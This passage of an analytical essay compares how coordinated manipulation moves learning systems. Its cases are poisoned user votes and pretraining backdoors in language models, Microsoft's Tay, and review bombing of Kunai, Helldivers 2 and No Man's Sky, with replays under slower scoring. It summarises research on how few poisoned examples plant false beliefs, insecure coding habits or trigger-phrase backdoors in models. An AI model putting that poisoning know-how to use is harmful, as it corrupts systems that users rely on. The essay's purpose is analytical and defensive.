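Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a company that checked a new model only for a loss of general ability would probably have missed the change.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In experiments with up to 5,000 training items, up to 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the invented animals and about false financial news. With 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. An attacker who could insert examples directly into the training set raised that rate to 93% with only 200 of 2,000 items. Restricting attackers to asking and voting therefore gave considerable protection.

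It gave less protection for computer code. The attacker voted for programs that skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website. After training on 2,000 items, 200 of them poisoned, the model produced the insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a fact that contradicts its earlier training. If so, a campaign might more easily change a chatbot's tone or habits than the facts it states.

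The training method also matters. When the researchers repeated the animal experiment with DPO, they reported only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers. They describe the effects as comparable to KTO's and conclude that both methods share the weakness. But the multiple-choice figure is far below 51% or 65%, and it started at 5%. The experiment shows at most that some effect remains when the method changes.

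### Why ordinary votes did not dilute the false ones

The study's most important result is that poisoned votes made the model more likely to choose false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The model chose the false story in 34% of multiple-choice questions without any poisoned votes, and in 73% with 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones.

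The poisoned items made up 1% of the total. Suppose the model's answer were an average, with clean votes holding it at 34% and poisoned votes pulling towards 100%. The formula for a plain average would then predict

*0.99 × 34% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 34.7%*

The actual increase was 39 points instead of 0.7, or nearly 60 times as much.

The average is misleading because it treats all the votes as votes on the same question. The clean items were requests and answers on many subjects, and a vote for a good recipe contains no information about the S&P 500. The attacker cast 1% of all the votes but probably close to 100% of those about the false story. Similarly, if a shopping site scores each product separately and all 100 ratings of one kettle are false, 10,000 honest ratings of other products don't correct the kettle's score.

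A language model is less neatly divided than a shopping site, because every vote adjusts many of the same parameters. Hillel and colleagues propose that the adjustments from clean votes are nevertheless "largely orthogonal" to those from poisoned ones. Orthogonal means at right angles, so movement in one direction causes none in the other, just as walking north takes no one further east. A model with billions of parameters can move in a great many directions.

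To see what this implies, let *gᵢ* be the direction in which vote *i* pushes the parameters, and let *g* be the direction that makes the false answer more likely. For small updates, the total change in the false answer's score is roughly proportional to

*g₁·g + g₂·g + g₃·g + …*

where each product is positive if the vote helps the false answer, negative if it hurts it, and zero if the two directions are at right angles. If every poisoned vote contributes *a*, 100 of them contribute 100*a*. Clean votes on unrelated subjects contribute small amounts that are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel one another. If their typical size is *b*, the sum of 10,000 of them is typically about √10,000 × *b*, or 100*b*. When a clean vote has a tenth of a poisoned vote's influence on this question, all 10,000 together typically amount to only a tenth of the poisoned total, and they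 are as likely to add to it as to reduce it.

The argument depends on clean votes having almost no consistent effect on the false answer. If each clean vote pushed against that answer with 1% of a poisoned vote's strength, 10,000 clean votes would cancel the 100 poisoned ones. The 73% result suggests that votes rewarding general caution or accuracy, which might be expected to push against the false answer, did so only weakly in this experiment. The researchers did not measure the directions, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

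Training in small groups of examples also prevents clean data from diluting poisoned items. In Hillel and colleagues' standard set-up, the model's parameters change after every 33 items, so a poisoned item supplies about 3% of the update in which it appears, whether the training set holds 1,000 items or 10,000. Adding clean data adds updates but doesn't shrink the ones that contain poisoned items. By contrast, each vote in a lifetime average of 10,100 votes would have a weight of only about 0.01%.

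The earlier bounds for averages still make sense if the campaign's share is measured only among votes on the same subject. By that measure, the attacker faced hardly any opposing votes. The gaslight trolls in Ju and colleagues' test had the same advantage, as does the first reviewer of a new product. Cancelling 100 false votes about the S&P 500 would take honest votes on the same subject, which few users have any reason to cast.

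This result is striking, but the test was narrow. It used small models, one training method and questions with two possible answers, and the model already favoured the false story about a third of the time. Models repeated false news in open-ended answers only after training on far more poisoned data. Hillel and colleagues also note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine.

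### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

A much larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Some of the documents were intended to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger phrase appears, in this case by producing gibberish.

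The backdoor worked in models of every size when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Success therefore required a minimum number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training text hardly mattered.

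Users vote on a model's answers after pretraining, so their feedback is more like fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that Souly and colleagues also tested. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public service.

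Other tests support the explanation based on updates. When the researchers put many poisoned examples in the same update, it took more of them to make the backdoor work. They suggest that the model has to be updated on poisoned examples a certain number of times to learn the behaviour, which would explain why adding clean updates in between has so little effect.

A backdoor weakened when training continued on clean data after the poisoning stopped. In one set of experiments, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack gradually became less reliable over at least 1,700 further updates. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned examples, in ways they could not explain. A single half-life can describe how a fading average loses old data, but not how these language models forgot the backdoor.

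A backdoor is especially easy for an attacker to plant, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase and so provides no examples to counter the poisoned ones. The attackers could also write the poisoned documents themselves, which a user who only votes cannot do. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows. Even their largest model was small by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the same threshold applies to today's leading systems.

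*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preferences to a stored training set may need a large number of them. It also cites later work in which attackers succeed by reversing a small, carefully chosen subset of existing preferences. Both findings can hold if some changes to a model require far fewer false preferences than others, as the difference between insecure code and invented animals would suggest.

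### Defences and what they would block

The same 2026 paper proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of reversed preferences, including ones chosen by an attacker. According to its review of earlier work, most robust methods for stored preference data dealt with random errors, such as careless labelling. Random errors tend to cancel out, but an attacker's votes all push the same way. Even a method that limits the damage across the whole training set might leave an obscure subject exposed if no honest user has voted on it.

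Ju and colleagues' filter would probably have trouble with such a subject too. It flags a vote that differs from the prediction of a model trained on the rest of the data. If one person has cast 200 votes for the same false claim and nobody else has mentioned it, the rest of the data will include most of those votes, and the model's prediction may well match the vote being checked.

A company could instead limit how much any one account can contribute on a subject. That would stop the lone attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* but, like the proposal to stop Tay learning from any single user, would do little against a forum whose members act together. The company could also require a minimum number of votes from unconnected users before training on a subject. This would delay training longest on rare subjects, which get the fewest honest votes.

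These rules would also slow down honest corrections. If a company really does cancel a product and 100 customers vote against a chatbot's outdated answer, it helps them that 10,000 votes on other subjects will not dilute theirs. As with ratings, the developer cannot tell from the votes alone which campaign is right and has to check the claim itself, for example against a reliable news source. For a factual question, this is often easier than working out who cast the votes.

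## Replaying the episodes with slower learners

A replay recalculates a past episode after changing the learner's memory, update threshold or delay. It requires the number of ordinary votes the learner received, the number of votes the campaign cast, and the campaign's duration. If everything else stays the same, the replay shows how much less the campaign would have moved the learner's output. A second run gives the altered learner a steady series of votes that reflect a real change, and shows how long users would have waited to learn of that change.

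### What a replay has to assume

The most doubtful assumption is that the group would have behaved the same way whatever happened to the score. More people joined the attack on Tay once they saw it working, so a slower learner might have attracted a smaller crowd. A determined group might instead have kept going until the score moved. The replay could therefore understate or overstate the benefit of slower learning.

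A replay also has to separate honest votes from campaign votes. Among reviews of The Last of Us Part II that mentioned technical matters, Cantone and colleagues found that 34% gave the game 0 or 1 and 30% gave it 10. They warn that reviewers can hide ideological motives by writing only about technical faults.

That game had a score of 3.5 two days after release, but the campaign's share of the votes depends on what honest players would have given it. If all the campaign's votes were 0, it cast 56% of the total if honest players would have averaged 8, but only 30% if they would have averaged 5. No reviews from before the campaign exist to show what that average was, so a replay of this episode would be guesswork.

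The replays below also assume that ordinary votes arrive at a steady rate. The Steam replay relies on news reports from different hours of the same weekend, and those reports don't always agree. The results of the replays could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

### Tay: a delay, a longer memory and a threshold

A 24-hour delay before Tay could tweet newly learned material would have kept anything its attackers taught it out of its tweets until Microsoft shut it down, but users could still have dictated abuse for it to repeat. Ottenheimer attributed almost all of the objectionable tweets to dictation, so the delay would probably have prevented only a small part of the harm. If Microsoft had left Tay running and nobody had reviewed the first day's material, Tay could have begun tweeting any learned abuse on the second day.

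A longer memory would have helped even less. Suppose, for illustration, that Tay received 96,000 messages, that a tenth of them were hostile, and that it chose its replies at random from everything it had stored. To keep hostile messages to 1% of the store, Microsoft would have needed to add about 864,000 harmless ones before the launch. At 100 tweets a minute, Tay would still have posted about one hostile tweet a minute. If 1% of votes are hostile, an average rating changes little, but each abusive tweet does harm on its own.

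Nobody can confidently set an update threshold based on distinct users, because nobody knows how many people took part in the campaign. Suppose Tay had adopted a phrase only after 500 accounts had used it. At 100 messages a minute, Tay would have taken about 83 hours to adopt a harmless new slang word that appeared in one message in 1,000, each from a different person. Even with that delay, the threshold might have been too low to keep the campaign out.

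### Kunai: too few votes to protect

If Kunai's Metacritic score was a plain average and every false vote was a 0, its fall from 8.1 to 1.7 took about 3.8 false votes for each honest one.

A site can give new products some inertia by adding built-in votes, which are imaginary votes at a typical score. Suppose Metacritic had added *B* built-in votes of 8.1 for every honest vote Kunai had. After the attack, the score would have been

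*8.1(1 + B) / (1 + B + 3.8)*

To keep this above 7.1, *B* has to be about 26. If Kunai had 100 honest votes, that means 2,600 built-in ones.

So many built-in votes would hide the quality of almost any new game. With 26 built-in votes for each honest one, a game that every player rated 0 would score 7.8, and one that every player rated 10 would score 8.2. A game would need 26 times as many votes as Kunai had for its score to move halfway from the built-in value to its players' real opinion.

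Even this calculation is generous, because it sets the built-in votes at Kunai's own average, while a real site would have to use the same figure for every new game. If that figure were 7, Kunai's score would have been 7.04 before the attack and 6.2 after it.

Grouping votes by day would have worked better against an attack this short. If Kunai had been collecting votes for ten days, with an average of 8.1 on each of the first nine, a final day of all zeros would have lowered the score only to 7.3.

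### Helldivers 2: one weekend under four kinds of memory

Helldivers 2 is a co-operative shooting game made by Arrowhead and published by Sony. On Friday 3 May 2024, Sony announced that PC players would soon have to link a PlayStation Network (PSN) account. According to PC Gamer's *Steam review bombing is gaming's most powerful method of protest*, PSN was unavailable in 177 countries, so owners there faced losing access to a game they had paid for. Sony dropped the plan late on Sunday.

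The published figures are enough to estimate Helldivers 2's Steam score with several memory lengths. MeinMMO's *Helldivers 2 receives thousands of negative reviews on Steam* reports that early in the protest, 83% of all reviews and 80% of those from the last 30 days were positive. GamesRadar+'s *Helldivers 2 Steam rating nosedives* reports that two days into the protest, the game had almost 470,000 reviews, including 190,000 from the last 30 days, and players had posted over 144,000 negative ones in those two days.

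Video Games Chronicle's *Helldivers 2 Steam reviews see a huge positive turn* reports that 95% of reviews were negative on Friday and 96% on Saturday. At those rates, the 144,000 negative reviews means there were about 151,000 reviews over the two days. Subtracting these from the 190,000 leaves about 39,000 ordinary reviews for the other 28 days, or 1,400 a day. It also leaves about 319,000 reviews from before the protest.

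The first day's figure comes from a 3 May item in Henderson's *Helldivers 2 Steam Reviews Drop to ‘Mixed’ Over PSN Linking Controversy*, which mentions nearly 37,000 negative reviews that day. The table assumes that ordinary reviews were spread evenly over the month and were 80% positive throughout.

| Memory | Before the protest | During 3 May | After two days | Wait to register half of a genuine change |
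|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 7 days | 80% | 18% | 8% | 3.5 days |
| Last 30 days | 80% | 43% | 20% | 15 days |
| All-time | 83% | 75% | 58% | About 230 days |
| Average of 30 daily scores | 80% | 78% | 75% | 15 days |

The last column assumes that a genuine change leaves the number of reviews at 1,400 a day.

These estimates fit what Steam displayed at the time. According to Ribeiro, a game needs 80% positive reviews for Steam's "Very Positive" label, 70% for "Mostly Positive" and 40% for "Mixed", and the worst labels start below 20%. GamesRadar+ reported an all-time score of "Mixed" and a 30-day score of "Overwhelmingly Negative". VideoGamer's *Helldivers 2 is no longer the most negatively reviewed game* puts the low point at around 19%, which must refer to the 30-day score.

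Helldivers 2's all-time score fell 25 points while its 30-day score fell 60, so counting all reviews instead of only recent ones made the drop about 58% smaller. Most of that protection came from the game's popularity at launch, which had brought it 267,000 reviews about a month after release, according to Tech4Gamers' *Helldivers 2 Has Accumulated 200K Positive Steam Reviews*. If the same crowd had attacked a game with a tenth as many earlier reviews, the all-time score would have fallen to 18%.

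Ribeiro's data suggest that a 30-day memory gives only modest protection in other episodes too. Ribeiro divided each game's history into fixed windows and measured how much of each affected window came from a period that Valve had marked as a review bomb. The median was 93% for 10-day windows and 61% for 30-day windows. The marked periods also contain ordinary reviews, so the campaigns' shares were lower.

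Averaging the daily scores prevented 92% of the displacement, with the same 15-day wait as the ordinary 30-day score. But the comparison slightly favours averaging, because a real fault would also have brought a flood of reviews. If an update had broken the game and 151,000 people had complained that weekend, buyers would have seen a warning in the ordinary 30-day score by Sunday, while the average of daily scores would still have been 75%.

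A fading memory slow enough to keep the score nearly still during the protest would have made it too slow to track genuine changes. If 151,000 votes moved the score only a tenth of the way, it would need 22 times as many, by the earlier calculation, to register nine tenths of a genuine change. That is about 3.3 million votes, which would take six and a half years to collect at 1,400 reviews a day.

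### How many reviews the protest produced

The protest continued after GamesRadar+'s report, and sources give different totals for the whole weekend. Video Games Chronicle counted roughly 218,000 negative reviews after the announcement, while Push Square's *Helldivers 2 User Reviews* (2024) put the figure at around 300,000. The all-time score would have fallen to about 50% by the first count and 44% by the second, both above the 40% cut-off that affects a game's visibility.

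Sony's reversal set off a second campaign. Moderators of the game's Reddit community launched "Operation Clean Up", which asked players to change their negative reviews to positive ones. Video Games Chronicle reported that reviews were 80% positive on Monday and 94% positive the next day. VideoGamer found that total negative reviews had dropped from over 369,000 to 237,594 and the score was back above 70%.

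The all-time score recovered so quickly only because Steam stores each review and lets its author change it. If nobody had changed a review and the score had started from 50%, ordinary reviews arriving at 1,400 a day, 80% of them positive, would have taken just over two years to bring it back to 70%. A system that stores only a running average, as the simplest fading memory does, can't let people correct their earlier votes because it keeps no record of them.

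Waiting a week before counting reviews would have kept the whole protest out of the score until after Sony gave in. By then, players had removed or reversed about 131,000 negative reviews, roughly 40% of the protest's total by VideoGamer's figures. The remaining reviews would still have lowered the score, but a week later.

It is also hardest here to believe that people would have behaved the same way. GamesRadar+ quotes Arrowhead's community manager as saying that bad reviews and refunds gave the studio more pull in its discussions with Sony. If the review score had hardly moved, Sony might have kept the requirement.

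Whether a slower score would have been better depends on the buyer. PC Gamer's writer thought that the protesters did not believe Helldivers 2 was a bad game, and that a newcomer looking for something to play with friends had no way to know this. But for a buyer in a country without PSN, the protest was an accurate warning while Sony's plan stood. Separate scores by country might have served both buyers.

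### What an all-time memory costs

Two years later, the all-time score still lagged behind new players' opinions. In August 2026 Steam rated Helldivers 2 "Very Positive" on 3,193 recent reviews but only "Mostly Positive" on all 832,720. Steam's page doesn't give percentages, but if the all-time score was 75% and new reviews were 90% positive, it would take another 416,000 reviews to reach 80%. At about 3,200 reviews a month, that would take nearly 11 years.

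A month of unusually good reviews makes little difference to a game's all-time score on Steam. PC Gamer's *Helldivers 2 hits overwhelmingly positive recent reviews on Steam* describes a month in which the game gained over 29,000 positive reviews and lost 2,225 negative ones. With 938,882 reviews in total, the change would have raised an all-time score in the mid-70s by about one percentage point.

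A score that learns slowly also takes longer to reflect real improvements, as happened with No Man's Sky, a space exploration game from Hello Games. It came out in August 2016 with many faults and missing features, and the studio kept updating it for years. Engadget's *No Man's Sky finally has a 'very positive' rating on Steam* reports that the game's all-time score was "Overwhelmingly Negative" shortly after launch and had risen to "Mixed" after two years. On 27 November 2024, more than eight years after launch, the score reached 80% positive, based on nearly 246,000 reviews.

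At about the same time, 96% of recent reviews were positive, according to Gamereactor's *More than eight years after launch, No Man's Sky's redemption arc*. The all-time score was still 16 points lower. If later reviews stayed at 96% positive, the game would need another 410,000 of them to raise its all-time score to 90%, far more than it had ever received.

The game improved gradually, so it is harder to say when the score should have reached 80%. But a "Mixed" score is below 70%, and it can rise to 80% only if the votes added to it are more than 80% positive. So unless many people changed their old reviews, the reviews posted after the first two years must have been more than 80% positive overall. A score that started afresh in 2018 could have shown "Very Positive" years before the all-time score did.

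A simple model shows roughly how long the delay is. Suppose the game had a score of 40% in August 2018 and that later reviews were consistently 96% positive. The all-time score would then reach 80% once there were 2.5 later reviews for each early one, or about 176,000 later reviews and 70,000 early ones out of a total of 246,000. If the later reviews arrived at a steady rate, the all-time score took two and a half years to reflect half of the improvement and would take more than 22 years to reflect nine tenths. A score based on only the last 30 days would have reflected nine tenths in 27 days.

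Part of the apparent improvement may have come from a change in who wrote reviews. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) studies a prompt on Steam that asks players for a review. In its sample, 81.0% of the 7.6 million reviews from before the prompt (January 2017 to September 2019) were positive, compared with 91.4% of the 9.2 million from after it (December 2019 to January 2021). The two sets cover somewhat different games, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

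A ten-point effect could not explain a rise from below 40% to 96%, but it could have brought the 2024 milestone forward by years. If later reviews in the simple model had been only 86% positive, it would have taken 6.7 of them for each early review to bring the score to 80%, and No Man's Sky would not have reached it yet. A score with a short memory would have had the same problem, because it would have shown the prompt's effect within weeks, as if games across Steam had suddenly improved.

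Steam also showed a recent score for No Man's Sky throughout these years, so buyers who looked at both scores could see that newer players liked it. The long delay would have done much more damage on a site that showed only a lifetime average.

### Would a patient group simply wait?

One objection is that the slower learners in these replays work only against impatient groups. If a learner limits how much a group can influence it in one weekend, the group can spread its votes over a month.

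The objection is right about daily averages. If the same 151,000 Helldivers 2 reviewers had posted about 5,000 reviews a day for 30 days, alongside the usual 1,400, each day's score would have been about 21%. The average of the 30 daily scores would then have been about 21% too, compared with 75% when the reviews came over a weekend. Kunai's attacker could also have defeated daily averages by adding 3.8 false votes for every honest one each day until the untouched days no longer counted.

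Posting reviews slowly doesn't help a group lower an all-time score. Lowering Helldivers 2's score from 83% to 78% in one burst would have taken about 20,000 negative reviews. A group posting 200 a day would have needed about 37,000 over six months, because honest players would have kept adding their own reviews.

Over a long campaign, though, the group's share of the votes matters more than the length of the learner's memory. The share limits how far the campaign can move the score, as with the ceiling that Kloft and Laskov derived, and a longer memory only delays reaching that limit.

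To keep a score at 70% when it would otherwise be 80%, for example, a group has to write one eighth of all reviews, all of them negative. In spring 2024, when Helldivers 2 was getting 1,400 ordinary reviews a day, that meant 200 negative ones a day. Since Steam counts only buyers' reviews, one per account, a year-long campaign against the 30-day score would have needed about 73,000 owners. By August 2026, the game was getting about 106 reviews a day, so 15 negative ones a day would have been enough, or about 5,500 owners in a year.

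Patient manipulation is therefore hard against a popular product on a site that checks purchases. It is easier when a product gets few votes, or when anyone can vote again with a new email address. Giving the system a longer memory doesn't change this. The better defence against a patient group is to make each extra vote harder to obtain or to attract more honest votes.

Campaigns may rarely last that long, since most participants in Ribeiro's data joined only one review bomb. However, those participants had no reason to be patient, because they could move a recent score within days. They would have a reason if a site made its score change more slowly.

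### The episodes compared

The table compares the replays. For the two games, the share of harm stopped is the reduction in the largest fall in score, measured against Metacritic's actual score for Kunai and Steam's 30-day score for Helldivers 2. The row on Turkish Twitter trends uses Elmas and colleagues' finding that attackers usually deleted their posts within ten minutes. The table omits language models trained on votes because these formulas do not apply to them. In experiments, unrelated honest votes failed to dilute false ones.

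| Episode | Inertia tested | Share of harm stopped | Delay for a genuine change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, replies learned from users | 24-hour delay | All while Tay was online, if there were any | One day | Low, because Tay may not have learned from its attackers |
| Tay, dictated tweets | 24-hour delay on learned material | None | One day | High |
| Kunai | 26 built-in votes per honest vote | 84% | 26 times as many votes as Kunai had, to register half | Medium, because it assumes a plain average and votes of 0 |
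| Helldivers 2 | All-time memory | 58% | About 230 days to register half | Medium |
| Helldivers 2 | Average of 30 daily scores | 92%, but almost none if the group spreads its votes over a month | 15 days to register half | Medium for the weekend, low if the group adapts |
| Helldivers 2 | Seven-day delay | All for a week, then about 40% | Seven days | Low, because Sony might not have reversed its decision |
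| No Man's Sky | All-time memory | No campaign to stop | About two and a half years to register half | Low for the exact figure, high that it took years |
| Turkish Twitter trends | Ten-minute wait, then a recount without deleted posts | Probably most | Ten minutes | Low, because attackers could leave their posts up for longer |
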